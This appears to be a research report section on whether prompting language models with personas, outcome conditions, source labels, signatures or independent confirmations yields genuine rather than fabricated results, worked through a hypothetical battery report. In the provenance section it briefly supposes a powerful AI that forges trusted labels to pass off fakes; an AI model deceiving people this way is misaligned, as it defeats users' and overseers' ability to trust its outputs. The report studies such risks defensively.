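Multiple-choice tests can't show whether a persona changes a long piece of writing, such as the one the user wants from the battery prompt. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini and had a second model score the answers out of five. A generic expert prompt raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.638 to 3.823 and lowered the score for clarity from 4.896 to 4.716. The accuracy score was almost the same without the expert prompt (4.054) as with it (4.052). More closely matched roles increased depth further but did not improve accuracy.

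The answers therefore looked more expert but were no more correct, at least as the second model rated them. This change doesn't help a reader tell a sound electrolyte recipe from an invented one.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, came closest to measuring invented content. They took real requests in which users had assigned a role to a chatbot and made a copy of each without the role. They then had eight models continue both versions as conversations with a simulated user. One measure counts specific details asserted without support, such as statistics, studies and named institutions. They call it "non-fabrication", but in this report's terms it is closer to a measure of confabulation, and nobody checked whether the details were false.

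Adding a persona lowered this score in six of the eight models, with changes ranging from −2.45 to +0.91 percentage points. The fall disappeared after adjustment for answer length. Personas made the models write more, and longer answers have more room for unsupported details. Three human annotators agreed only moderately with the scoring model on this measure, so Ji and colleagues treat it as evidence of the direction of the effect but not its size.

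Of 321 failures by one large model given a persona, about a third were unsupported statistics and a quarter were names of people, organisations or other entities. A fake battery report would need similar material. In four of the models, the score dropped by 7 to 8 points between the first and second turns of the conversation and did not recover, because it covered everything the model had written so far.

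The losses in following instructions were much larger. Every model became worse, by 17 to 30 points, at obeying explicit requirements that a program could check, such as a word count or a forbidden keyword. Adjusting for length made almost no difference. If this carries over to longer prompts, a user who describes an eminent electrochemist and also asks for a list of every failed cell may get a response that sounds like the electrochemist but omits the list.

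These results suggest that describing the worker in a process conditional can change the substance of an answer as well as its tone, even when it doesn't make the answer more reliable. In one pair of conversations, a user asked for a way to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Without a role, the model produced an outline of a generic prediction pipeline. When the user added "as a data scientist", the answer included a method for handling rare cases in the data and a warning that large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, could be dangerous after a brain injury. Seven of the eight models scored higher for expert depth with a persona, and the overall gain remained after adjusting for length.

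For the battery, persona experiments give little evidence about whether describing a better team raises p, because they score the model's own answers. They are more relevant to k, the chance of a correct recipe once the predictor has inferred a real success. They suggest that describing a better team would not raise k much and would make invented recipes more detailed. They don't measure f, because none of them tested whether the model had inferred an honest author.

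### Training an agent to continue from a target score

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents to collect rewards, have studied outcome conditionals more directly. In return-conditioned learning, the agent learns from a stored record of earlier runs, as follows:

1. For each run, add up the rewards to get its final score, called the return.
2. Train a model to predict the action at each step from the situation and the return that the run went on to achieve.
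3. When the agent has to act, tell the model that a high return is coming.
4. Take the action that the model predicts.

The model is a predictor conditioned on a target score. This method can work well if high scores come from good actions, but it runs into problems when they come from luck.

Suppose an agent can either accept a payment of 5 or gamble. The gamble pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 1 on average. The stored record contains 1,000 runs with these invented figures:

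| Choice | Runs | Scored 10 | Scored 5 | Scored 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the payment | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 5 |
| Gamble | 500 | 50 | 0 | 450 | 1 |

If the user asks for a score of 10, the model predicts a gamble with certainty, because all 50 runs that scored 10 were gambles. The agent then gambles and earns 1 on average. If the user had asked for 5, the agent would have accepted the payment and earned 5.

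The prediction is correct, because a run that scores 10 is a gamble. More data would not help, since a million runs would show the same pattern. Conditioning on a score of 10 excludes the 450 gambles that lost, so it is a mistake to treat the action that usually precedes that score as one that reliably produces it.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that this failure can be severe in environments that involve chance. Their method groups runs in a way that doesn't depend on luck, then conditions on each group's average score. In the example, winning and losing gambles would go into one group with an average of 1, and accepted payments into another with an average of 5. Asking for the higher average then leads to accepting the payment. They tested the method on games that included the number puzzle 2048 and Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes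 moved at random. Their agents' scores were closer to the requested scores than those of agents using ordinary return-conditioning.

*When Does Return-Conditioned Supervised Learning Work for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) examines when the ordinary method is safe. Its guarantee requires an environment with very little randomness and a record in which the target score is not too rare. Let ε be the largest probability that an action has something other than its usual result, and α the share of runs that reach the target. The possible shortfall grows with ε/α and with the length of the run. In the gamble, ε is 0.1 and α is 0.05, so the ratio is 2. On a scale where the best score is 1, a shortfall of that size is more than the whole range, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

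The ratio resembles f/p in the battery example. A small amount of chance does little harm when the target is common, but it can account for most successes when the target is rare, just as a small f can when p is even smaller.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proposed a remedy closer to a process conditional. In *Dichotomy of Control*, they separate what an agent controls, its actions, from what it doesn't, such as dice rolls. The agent still conditions on a summary of how a run will go, but training removes information about chance events, so the summary may contain "the agent gambled" but not "the gamble paid off". They prove that, under this constraint, conditioning on a high-scoring future leads to high-scoring behaviour. Their agents did much better than ordinary return-conditioned ones where chance played a large part.

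#### Luck is not fabrication

The gambling example differs from fabrication because a gambler who scores 10 by luck really has scored 10, while a fabricated score is false. But in both cases, conditioning on a result selects everything that makes the result more probable, including things the user would not want to repeat. For example, good design, luck and fraud all produce reports of a durable battery.

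These remedies work less well against forgery than against luck. Averaging exposes a lucky gambler, because most of his other gambles fail, but not a forger who fakes every result, because his average reported score is high too. Conditioning on what the agent controls isn't enough either, because a forger controls whether to forge. For the battery, the user has to describe only choices that honest teams are as likely to make as forgers.

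A genuine battery result can also be misleading because of luck. A laboratory might cycle 200 cells, find one that keeps 90% of its capacity, and truthfully report it. If that cell lasted because of an accident in its assembly, nobody can reproduce the result from the recipe. The record is genuine and counts towards p, but the user has a poor electrolyte. A process conditional handles this case better if it specifies how many cells the team will test, and that the report will cover all of them, than if it only describes the staff.

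### Whether trained assistants are still predictors

The argument for process conditionals assumes that the model writes what would probably follow the prompt, which describes pretraining well. But most people use models that developers have trained further, first to follow instructions and then to earn high ratings or solve problems. These models might still predict text, but from a narrower range of documents. Or they might have learned to produce whatever earns reward, even when an author in the described situation would be unlikely to write it.

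Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible that many of these models are still predictors, but they are unsure, especially about models trained on human ratings. Their case rests partly on a kind of reinforcement learning that penalises the model for moving away from its original predictions. If training finds the exact optimum, the result has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

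Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The formula has the same shape as Bayes' rule, with the reward in place of the evidence. On this view, the developers have applied their own conditional, which amounts to "raters approved of this text".

That would preserve prediction but could still increase fabrication, because approval is an outcome and a convincing fake can earn it. In the staffed-team description, p = 0.01, f = 0.002 and 98.8% of reports describe no success. As an illustration, if raters liked reports of success enough to multiply their probability by 20 relative to reports of failure, about 20% of reports would claim success, up from 1.2%, and fakes would rise from 0.2% to about 3.3% of all reports. The training would therefore favor success even though the user's prompt leaves the result open. Fakes would still make up 17% of the claimed successes, because the raters in this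 example like real and fake successes equally.

Some experiments suggest that trained models still predict a stated author. One example is the two-year-old who describes cars badly. In another experiment, Salewski and colleagues had Vicuna choose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs while it played personas of different ages. Earnings rose with the persona's age up to 20 and did not change significantly from 20 to 60. Older personas also explored less and relied more on what they had already learned, as people do in psychological studies. The prompt didn't describe how children explore, so the model must have learned the pattern in training.

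Someone who doubts that assistants are predictors can accept all of this, because an assistant trained to obey would also imitate a child if the user asked it to. The experiments show that the model can still use information about a speaker after training, but not that it does so when nobody asks for an imitation, as when a prompt just opens with a laboratory's staff list.

The 2026 results of Hu and colleagues also fit both readings. The more heavily developers had trained a model to follow instructions, the more a persona affected it, whether the effect was helpful or harmful. A persona called "Safety Monitor" raised the rate at which models refused one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. A supporter of the prediction view could say that training made the models more responsive to conditionals. But the models got worse at mathematics when told that a mathematician was writing,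 which a good predictor of mathematicians should not do. This looks more like a learned reaction to role prompts than an inference about who wrote the text.

Hu and colleagues' strongest evidence against the prediction view comes from two models trained on the output of R1, which reasons at length before answering. Every persona, whatever its field, improved these models' scores in reasoning, coding and science, and matching the expert to the task added almost nothing. Hu and colleagues infer that any long, structured prompt triggered the style of reasoning the models had learned. If so, the descriptions of the worker helped because of their length and structure rather than their content. These models also complied with every harmful request in the safety tests, with or without the Safety Monitor, because their later training contained no examples of refusal.

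A defender of the theory could reply that the models still predict, but now predict transcripts from R1, in which a persona at the top makes little difference to what follows. Even so, if a model's later training has taught it that descriptions of the author hardly matter, a process conditional will not have the effect described in the previous section, whether or not the model counts as a predictor.

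The harmful effect of irrelevant details in the 2025 work of Luz de Araujo and colleagues is harder to explain. A predictor might reasonably respond to a name, which can carry real information about an author, but it is difficult to see how a colour would help it predict somebody's ability to answer the question. Both an imperfect predictor and a model that doesn't predict at all could pick up such accidental associations.

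Older models were imperfect at this kind of inference. Hubinger and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 to judge whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, which suggests that its judgments partly reflected when its training text ended. Yet it accepted a report of snow in New York dated July, and one about success in the midterm elections dated to a year without midterms. It also sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 and accepted the same article dated 2100. Such a model could easily miss the difference between a laboratory that logs its tests and one that doesn't.

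Newer models may do much better, but persona scores can't show whether they do. A more direct test would give the model descriptions of real laboratories, some with high success rates and some with low ones, and leave out their results. If the model predicts, the experiments in its reports should succeed about as often as each laboratory's did. If it mainly writes what raters like, the success rates in its reports should be too high and vary little between laboratories.

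## Requiring a trusted source

A user can also condition on provenance by telling the predictor where a report came from and how it reached its reader, for instance that the battery report appeared in a journal whose editors ask for the raw test data. If fakes get into that journal less often than real results do, a report found there is more likely to be genuine.

How much it helps to require a trusted source depends on who controls the statement about the source. A document's author can type a journal's name into it, a developer can attach a source label during training, or somebody can sign the document with a cryptographic key.

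### Names, labels and signatures

A publication's name in a text is weak evidence of the text's source because anyone can type it. "New York Times" appears in the newspaper's own articles, but also in parodies, hoaxes and forum posts about the newspaper, so a predictor trained on all of these can't infer much from the name alone. Hubinger and colleagues would prefer to condition on somebody having observed an article at nytimes.com. They list this among the useful conditionals that are hard to impose on current models.

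A label attached during training comes from the developer's software. When a crawler downloads a web page, it records the address, and the developer can put that address beside the text. A page's author can write that it comes from a newspaper, but would have to break into the newspaper's site to have the page recorded under the newspaper's address.

A cryptographic signature depends on a pair of keys, one that the signer keeps secret and one that the signer publishes. Software computes the signature from the secret key and the document, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if someone has changed even one character of the document. A forger without a laboratory's secret key can't sign in that laboratory's name, though a dishonest laboratory can still sign documents it has faked.

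### What a trusted channel is worth

Suppose the journal prints half of all real successes and 5% of faked ones. A real success is then ten times as likely as a faked one to be printed (a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.05 = 10). Of the million hypothetical laboratories, 1,000 really succeed, and the journal prints 500 of their reports. Another 5,000 fake a success, and the journal prints 250 of theirs. A predictor conditioned on the report appearing in the journal should assign a probability of 500 / 750, or 67%, to a real success, up from 17%.

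This result depends only on the ratio of the two printing rates. A journal that printed 5% of real successes and 0.5% of fakes would give the same result, although its reports would be ten times rarer.

The staffed team with logged tests starts from better odds, since 83% of its claims of success were already real, or 5 to 1. Requiring publication in the journal raises this to 50 to 1, or 98%. The 98% applies only to claims of success, because conditioning on a journal that seldom prints failures partly conditions on the outcome, even if the rest of the conditional describes only the process.

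The 98% figure also depends on the journal catching this team's fakes as easily as anyone else's, which is doubtful because the team's fakes already come with a matching log, and that is what the editors would ask for. If the journal printed 20% of such fakes instead of 5%, the likelihood ratio would fall to 2.5 and the share of real successes to 93%. When two safeguards look for the same fault, counting both in full overstates the protection they give.

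If the honest probability were openly changed from one in a thousand to one in a million, as for a much harder target, the million laboratories would produce only one real success. The journal would have an even chance of printing it but would still print 250 fakes, so only about 0.2% of the printed successes would be real. The predictor would assign more probability to somebody having deceived the editors than to the electrolyte working. For 90% of the printed successes to be real, the journal would have to stop all but one in 90,000 fakes.

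| Illustrative figures | Real without the label | Real with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Any laboratory, success stated | 17% | 67% |
| Staffed team, claims of success only | 83% | 98% |
| Any laboratory, p at one in a million | 0.02% | 0.2% |

In the same example, naming the journal does not help if its name is only text that anyone can type. Suppose that half of the forgers whom the journal rejected, or who never submitted, write its name on their reports anyway. The name then appears on 500 real reports and 2,625 fake ones. Only 16% of them are real, slightly less than if the prompt had named no journal.

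### Labels in the training text

Hubinger and colleagues propose labeling every training document with its date and web address. Ideally, both would go inside a block with reserved opening and closing markers, probably in random order, and the block would be inserted at random places in the document. They credit this ideal version to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds.

Random placement gives the block two uses. When the block comes before the text, the model learns what kind of text each source produces, so a user can ask for a report from a particular journal. The model also learns to infer the source from the text when the block comes afterwards. A user can paste in a battery report, add the block's opening marker and see which addresses the model rates as most probable. If these belong to sites for satire or company announcements, the user has reason to doubt the report before starting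 any lab work.

The date matters to users who want research from the future. Without a date label, a model may treat an article dated 2030 as the work of a present-day author who misdated it. Hubinger and colleagues hope that a label with a future date and the address of a reliable site would lead the model to produce its best attempt at a real article from that year. They also expect the address to make parody less likely, since a joke would more likely have appeared on another site.

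They also want developers to commit in advance to making every label in the training text as genuine as possible, and to make that commitment obvious to the model. Suppose sloppy processing puts the journal's label on 1% of fakes, whatever the editors do. Even if the journal never printed a fake, 50 fakes would appear under its label beside 500 real successes. The likelihood ratio could be at most 50, and real successes could make up at most 91% of the results under that label.

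The commitment covers only training. Hubinger and colleagues think users may still put false labels in prompts, as they must when they ask for an article that hasn't been written. Their reason is that the model should have learned to predict the developer's training data, not whatever people type later. They acknowledge that a model might instead learn to predict any stream of data that resembles its training text, in which case false labels in prompts could matter too. Developers who later train on logs of prompts would have to remove the false labels first.

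Even an honest labelling process can't guarantee that the content is genuine, because a label, like everything else in a prompt, is only an observation. A web address shows at most that the journal's server delivered the page. Someone may have broken into the server, or the editors may have accepted a forged log.

The powerful AI that Hubinger and colleagues fear may be hidden in the inferred world could also fake a label. It could get its report into the journal every time, whereas honest laboratories succeed only half the time. The label would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.5, halving the odds that the report is honest rather than forged by this AI. No choice of source can lower the probability of this forger below the model's initial estimate that it exists.

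### Signatures in a prompt

Hubinger and colleagues suggest ways to convince a model that an alignment textbook is real and not an April Fools' joke, such as cryptographically signed testimonials from researchers who agree with its solution. The battery report could likewise include a signed statement from a well-known electrochemist that she has examined the data.

A valid signature would show that someone with her key signed the statement. She could still be mistaken, and somebody could have bribed her or stolen the key. If the signature is the laboratory's, it rules out only fakes by outsiders impersonating the laboratory. If outsiders produce one in ten fakes, the signature has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which barely changes the 17%.

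In practice, the user also can't write a valid signature, because they don't have the electrochemist's secret key. In discussing whether a model can tell that it is reading a prompt, Hubinger and colleagues observe that some things, such as the factors of a very large number, are much easier to check than to produce. Signatures are designed to have the same property. A model that can check signatures would find that the one in the prompt is invalid and might infer that someone forged it. If the model can't check them, it would learn little more from a string of random characters than from a typed name.

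Hubinger and colleagues suggest leaving out future observations that nobody can fake today and letting the model fill the gap with whatever is most plausible. They worry that the gap could itself reveal the prompt. The developer could also check signatures while preparing the training text and record the result in the label. The user could then set "valid signature" in a prompt just as they would set an address. This would tie the label to a check that forgers find hard to pass, provided that the developer never records a false result. If the user has a real partner laboratory, it is easier to include a document that the laboratory has signed.

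### Whether models learn to use labels

Most research on source labels aims to make training more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the web domain before each document for the first 90% of training and omitted it for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without labels. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched the average score, over ten tests, of a model trained without labels on 50% more text.

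Adding a web address to the prompt changed the labelled model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The model answered 54.7% of questions correctly with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. The model itself was the same each time, which suggests that the address affected how reliable an author it imitated.

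Invented addresses also raised scores. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable one for each test, such as factquizmaster.com, and the labelled model's average rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. An ordinary model's score rose by only 0.1 points with the same addresses. These are small differences from single training runs. If they are real, the labelled model presumably responded to the words in the addresses, since it had not seen those addresses in training. This is a weakness for provenance, because the model might treat an address like honestbatterydata.org as trustworthy even though no site had earned that trust. A real address that occurred often in training is therefore a better choice.

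The words in the addresses aren't needed during training, however. The benefit remained when Gao and colleagues replaced the addresses with meaningless codes, and they concluded that labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A model can apparently learn what a source is like from its documents alone.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, used reserved markers much like those Hubinger and colleagues describe, though always at the start of the text. They compared full web addresses with topic labels and with scores from 0 to 5 for educational quality. Only the addresses made training faster. With five worked examples in each prompt, the address-trained model averaged 47.8% on nine tests, against 46.7% for an ordinary model. Without examples, the two were nearly equal. Adding the quality score to the address removed the gain. Fan and colleagues also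 could not reproduce the improvement Gao and colleagues found with their two-stage method, possibly because they used different data, models and tests.

The failure of the quality score is some evidence that training a model on a simple "trustworthy" tag may not work either. But the score came from a classifier that rated how educational a text was, and an educational text can be false.

Fan and colleagues also tried to strengthen a label's effect when the model writes. Their method samples each word from

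P(word without label) × [P(word with label) / P(word without label)]^γ

where γ = 1 gives the ordinary labelled prediction and a larger γ exaggerates the label's influence. They warn that the result is no longer a faithful probability distribution. It would be a poor way to get more real batteries, because it favours wording that is distinctive of the journal, and a competent forger uses the same wording.

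#### When the label is missing

Training with labels can make a model worse at inferring a source on its own. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues studied this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), using artificial languages they could fully control. Five two-way choices determined each document's grammar, giving 32 possible grammars. Half of the training documents carried a label that revealed some or all of these choices.

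Higuchi and colleagues then gave the models unlabelled openings to complete. With an opening of five symbols, a model trained without labels produced a grammatical sequence 81% of the time, and one trained with full labels never did. With 25 symbols the two were about equal, at 82% and 83%. Tests of the models' internal states showed the same pattern, as the label-trained models could barely identify the grammar from a short opening. Those models predicted much better with labels.

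A user of a label-trained model should therefore either supply the label or write a long prompt. A short unlabelled extract from the battery report could be the worst choice, because the model may have lost some of its ability to distinguish a laboratory record from a press release.

Putting some labels after the text might prevent this loss, since the model would have to practise inferring the source. Higuchi and colleagues did not train their models to predict labels. Neither did Gao and colleagues, who had found in early trials that doing so slightly lowered test scores. *Beyond URLs* (2025), by contrast, places some labels at the end of documents and trains the model to predict them. It also uses finer grades of quality and topic than Fan and colleagues did.

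### Learning which sources to believe

A model could recognise a journal's style without learning that the journal's reports are more often true. Two lines of work with artificial data come closer to testing whether models learn which sources are reliable.

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixing useful facts with seven times as much junk greatly reduced how much useful knowledge a model stored. Putting a special symbol before every useful document, much like adding "wikipedia.org" to every Wikipedia paragraph, reversed much of the loss. A model trained on each useful fact 300 times then stored about as much as one trained on each fact 100 times with no junk. Nobody told the model what the symbol meant. However, the junk consisted of random facts that were useless for predicting anything else, and recognizing such junk is easier than detecting a careful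 lie.

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, did include false statements in their training data. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a model on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags, one used only for statements that agreed with the answers and the other only for statements that didn't. In a second round of training, they used new statements with each tag but no questions that could show which were true.

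Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when the statement had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size and with how consistently the tags had matched the truth. So a model can learn in training to rely more on one source than another, even if the source's label is a random string.

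When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly whom an alias stood for, it answered more accurately if the statement about that alias had carried a third, unfamiliar tag than if it had carried the reliable one. This result remains unexplained, though perhaps the model had learned to discount the unreliable source more than it had learned to rely on the reliable one.

In some versions of the experiment, the reliable tag was occasionally attached to false statements and the unreliable tag to true ones. If the tags were accurate often enough, the model absorbed false statements tagged reliable more than true statements tagged unreliable. A sensible reader might do the same, but it means that a forgery becomes more convincing once it gets into the trusted journal.

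### Sources named in the text

Users of today's models usually can't set a training label, so they have to name the source in the prompt. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) examined a related question by giving five models pairs of conflicting web extracts, for instance on whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Adding scientific references to an extract or rewriting it in a neutral tone did not make the models' answers agree with it more often, and sometimes made them agree less often. Adding an opening sentence saying the extract was about the question made them agree considerably more often.

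Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and publication dates, so their experiment is about how a text looks, not where it came from. But it suggests that references and sober language would have done little to make those models treat a battery report as genuine, though all five models are now old.

Naming a source outright has a clearer effect. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information, each piece attributed to a government, a newspaper, a social media user or another person. Eleven models preferred governments and newspapers to both kinds of individual, and governments ranked first overall, followed by newspapers. The models also preferred the more popular of two sources.

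This is useful to someone writing a prompt, because the name influences the model, but it is equally useful to a forger. The attributions in the experiment were only words in the prompt, which anyone could have typed, and the models still followed them.

A ranking of sources is also not enough for the calculation above, which needs a likelihood ratio of about the right size. A model that ranks the journal higher but gives its label a ratio of only 2 would infer a real success 29% of the time instead of 67%. With a ratio of 1,000, it would almost never infer a fake. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that models get this ratio right. It found that a language model's stated confidence did not properly reflect the unreliability of its evidence, even though the model could use such evidence to reach correct answers.

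### Storing reports as claims

Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor that stores claims separately from facts. It could use the source attached to each claim to learn which sources are reliable and weigh them accordingly. In one of their examples, a Flat Earth Society page stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The predictor should give that claim a negligible probability of being true, because it conflicts with almost everything else in the data.

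During training, the system must always consider "the claim is true" as one possible explanation of why the source made it, alongside others such as error or deceit. If a source's claims regularly match the direct measurements, the system should learn that the source is reliable without anyone having to label it.

For the battery, the record would be that a named laboratory reported 90% capacity in a given journal on a given date. The user could then ask for the probability that the cell actually kept 90%, and with the illustrative figures the system should answer 67%. A text predictor with source labels would only continue the article, so the user would have to guess whether the reported success was real.

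Bengio and colleagues assume that explanations in terms of facts will prevail over imitation of what people write, and that the distinction will carry over to subjects with few direct measurements. Both assumptions still need testing. The sorting of claims from facts could also go wrong. The researchers expect rare errors and suggest checking data quality and having the system decline to answer when it is too uncertain. A forged test log is a likely place for such an error because it looks like a direct measurement. It should enter the data as the laboratory's claim, but if it enters as a fact, the system can't take the laboratory's reliability into account.

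## Requiring independent corroborating records

A user who conditions on one trusted source still depends on that source being honest and hard to fool. The user can also require a corroborating record from someone else. For the battery, this might be a second laboratory's report of measuring the same capacity. How much this helps depends on whether someone who faked the first record could also have produced the second.

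### What independence means here

Two records are independent in the sense needed here if, given that somebody faked the success, one false record does not make the other more likely. Writing A and B for two records that both report success:

P(B | fake, A) = P(B | fake)

The definition of independence has to be conditional on the fake, because useful records are never independent otherwise. Two honest laboratories tend to agree because the electrolyte either lasts or doesn't, so we can learn from their agreement whether it lasts. Their agreement is less reliable evidence when they have some other reason to agree.

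A press release and the news coverage based on it are not independent. If the laboratory faked the result, a reporter working from its press release would write much the same article as about a real success. The article therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and ten more based on the same release add almost nothing. An article would add a little evidence if the reporter had asked an outside chemist to inspect the data.

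Two test machines that save their readings on one computer are only partly independent. A faulty sensor in one machine doesn't affect the other, but a wrong software setting or a chemist with the password could falsify both sets of readings. The setting and the chemist are each a common cause, a single source of error or deceit that can falsify several records at once.

Two laboratories with separate samples come closest to independence, provided the second one mixes the electrolyte itself. If the first laboratory supplies finished cells, it can doctor them, and an honest second laboratory will then report a misleading result. Even with separate samples, both laboratories might use a test protocol that overstates the cell's performance, or get their funding from the same company.

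### One, two and three confirmations

Suppose a second laboratory confirms a real success with probability 0.8 and a fake with probability 0.02. These figures are illustrative, like the others. The 0.8 allows for laboratories that fail to reproduce a real result, perhaps because of a bad batch of solvent. A confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.02 = 40.

If confirmations from further laboratories are independent, both when the success is real and when it is fake, their ratios multiply, giving 1,600 for two confirmations and 64,000 for three. The million hypothetical laboratories include 1,000 real successes and 5,000 fakes. Requiring one confirmation leaves 800 real successes and 100 fakes, raising the real share from 17% to 89%. Requiring two leaves 640 real successes and 2 fakes, a real share of 99.7%. Requiring three reduces the expected number of fakes to 0.04.

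The philosopher David Hume doubted that any number of witnesses could establish a miracle. The mathematician Charles Babbage used this kind of arithmetic to reply in *Chapter X. On Hume's Argument against Miracles*, from a book whose second edition appeared in 1838. He imagined witnesses who are right 99 times in 100. If two of them testify in 10,000 cases, they are both right in 9,801, disagree in 198, and are both wrong in one. For six such witnesses, the odds against all of them being wrong are about a million million to one. On Hume's principles, Babbage put the odds against a dead man returning to life at 200,000 million to one, so a joint error by six witnesses would be five times as improbable as the miracle.

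With the odds form of Bayes' rule, agreement among six witnesses has a likelihood ratio of 99⁶, or about 940,000 million. Dividing this by Babbage's odds against the miracle gives odds of about 4.7 to 1 in its favour, or a probability of about 82%. A seventh agreeing witness would raise the probability to 99.8%.

The weak point is Babbage's stipulation that the witnesses are "absolutely unknown to and unconnected with each other". Suppose instead there is a one-in-a-million chance that all six are repeating the same false story. That is a million times more likely than six separate errors, and it reduces the probability of the miracle from 82% to about 1 in 200,000. More witnesses wouldn't help if they were repeating the same story too.

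### When one fabricator controls every record

Now let 5% of the battery fabricators control every record. One of them might secretly own the other laboratories, for example. Such a fabricator can produce any number of confirmations with certainty. The remaining 95% still need each laboratory to make its own mistake, which happens 2% of the time. For k required confirmations, the likelihood ratio becomes:

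0.8^k / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02^k)

The top line is the probability that all k laboratories confirm a real success. The bottom line adds the share of fabricators who control everything to the share who get lucky k times.

| Confirmations required | Real successes left | Fakes left if independent | Likelihood ratio | Fakes left if 5% control every record | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 1 |
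| 1 | 800 | 100 | 40 | 345 | 11.6 |
| 2 | 640 | 2 | 1,600 | 252 | 12.7 |
| 3 | 512 | 0.04 | 64,000 | 250 | 10.2 |

With the common cause, the share of real successes rises from 70% after one confirmation to 72% after two, then falls to 67% after three. Of the original 5,000 fakes, 250 come from fabricators who control everything, so these pass every confirmation. The first confirmation cuts the other 4,750 to 95, and the second cuts them to about 2. The third has almost no ordinary fakes left to remove, but it still excludes a fifth of the remaining real successes, because any honest laboratory may fail to reproduce them. Requiring fourteen confirmations would bring the ratio below 1, making the prompt worse than the bare report.

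These records don't meet the definition of independence. Given a fake, the second laboratory has a 6.9% chance of confirming it. Once it has, a third laboratory has a 73% chance of confirming it too.

If laboratories always reproduced real successes, extra confirmations would do no harm, but the ratio could never exceed 20 or the share of real successes 80%. The harm would also be smaller if laboratories tended to fail to reproduce the same real successes, for instance because the published recipe omits a step. Later laboratories would then usually reproduce any real success that the first one had reproduced.

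With these figures, a third confirmation helps only if fewer than about one fabricator in 640 controls every record. Making such control rarer is usually better. If only 0.5% of fabricators controlled every record, then with two confirmations, 96% of the reported successes would be real. A user could aim for this by describing laboratories that belong to rival companies, buy their own materials and keep their own data.

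### Evidence that is too good

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, studied the same effect in other settings, including police line-ups, in which a witness tries to pick out the culprit from a row of people. Based on earlier experiments, they put the chance that a witness picks the suspect at 52% if he is guilty and about 13% if he is innocent. They assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that 90% of witnesses at a biased line-up pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty.

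If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, confidence in guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses, then falls. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Confidence falls because about half the witnesses at a fair line-up should fail to pick a guilty suspect, so a long run of identifications is more typical of a biased line-up.

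In the line-up, confidence falls back towards its starting point of 50%, because a biased line-up provides no evidence about guilt. In the battery case, the share of real successes falls further, towards zero, as the user requires more and more confirmations, because a fabricator who controls every record exists only where the success is fake.

Gunn and colleagues also examined a test that cryptographic software uses to check whether a number is prime. Each round of the test wrongly accepts a non-prime number at most a quarter of the time, so k rounds should all be wrong with probability at most 4^−k. But a stray memory error can make the program accept everything. If this has happened with probability p_f, the chance of a false acceptance is:

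4^−k × (1 − p_f) + p_f

This has the same form as the bottom line of the battery formula, with p_f in place of the 5%. However many rounds the software runs, the chance of error stays above p_f, because extra rounds don't remove the common cause. Gunn and colleagues recommend removing it with memory that detects and corrects its own errors.

#### A confirmation that fails

The paper connects these results to an old rule of Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that used 23 judges for most capital cases, had to acquit a defendant if every judge found him guilty. Gunn and colleagues assume that half of defendants are guilty and that there is a small chance the proceedings are biased. In their model, the probability of guilt falls as the judges approach unanimity. They caution that the exact curves are unlikely to be right, partly because judges talk to each other.

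A similar rule can help with the battery. Suppose three laboratories test the electrolyte and the user requires that exactly two of them confirm it. This leaves 384 of the 1,000 real successes and about 6 ordinary fakes. If fabricators who control every record always arrange three confirmations, none of their fakes remain. Real successes then make up 98.6% of the remaining cases, compared with 67% when all three laboratories must confirm it.

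This only works against a fabricator who doesn't expect it. If half of those who control everything included one failed replication, the share would drop to about 75%. A sophisticated forger might well do this, since slightly untidy results look more natural.

Requiring at least two confirmations out of three is safer, and gives 78% without assuming that the forger is careless. This beats every unanimous requirement in the table because it excludes fewer real successes. The user could also include the replications in the prompt as part of the process, for instance by saying that three other laboratories will test the electrolyte and publish whatever they find. The predictor would then supply failed replications as well as successful ones.

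### More cameras

Hubinger and colleagues recommend extra observations for a different problem, the risk that a predictor takes an alignment textbook for a joke or fiction. Besides signed testimonials, they suggest conditioning on several further observations:

- the textbook stays online for several days, and did not first appear on 1 April;
- other sources publish detailed technical analyses of it;
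- reliable news outlets report on it.

They call this "getting more cameras" and expect it to solve the problem in the long run.

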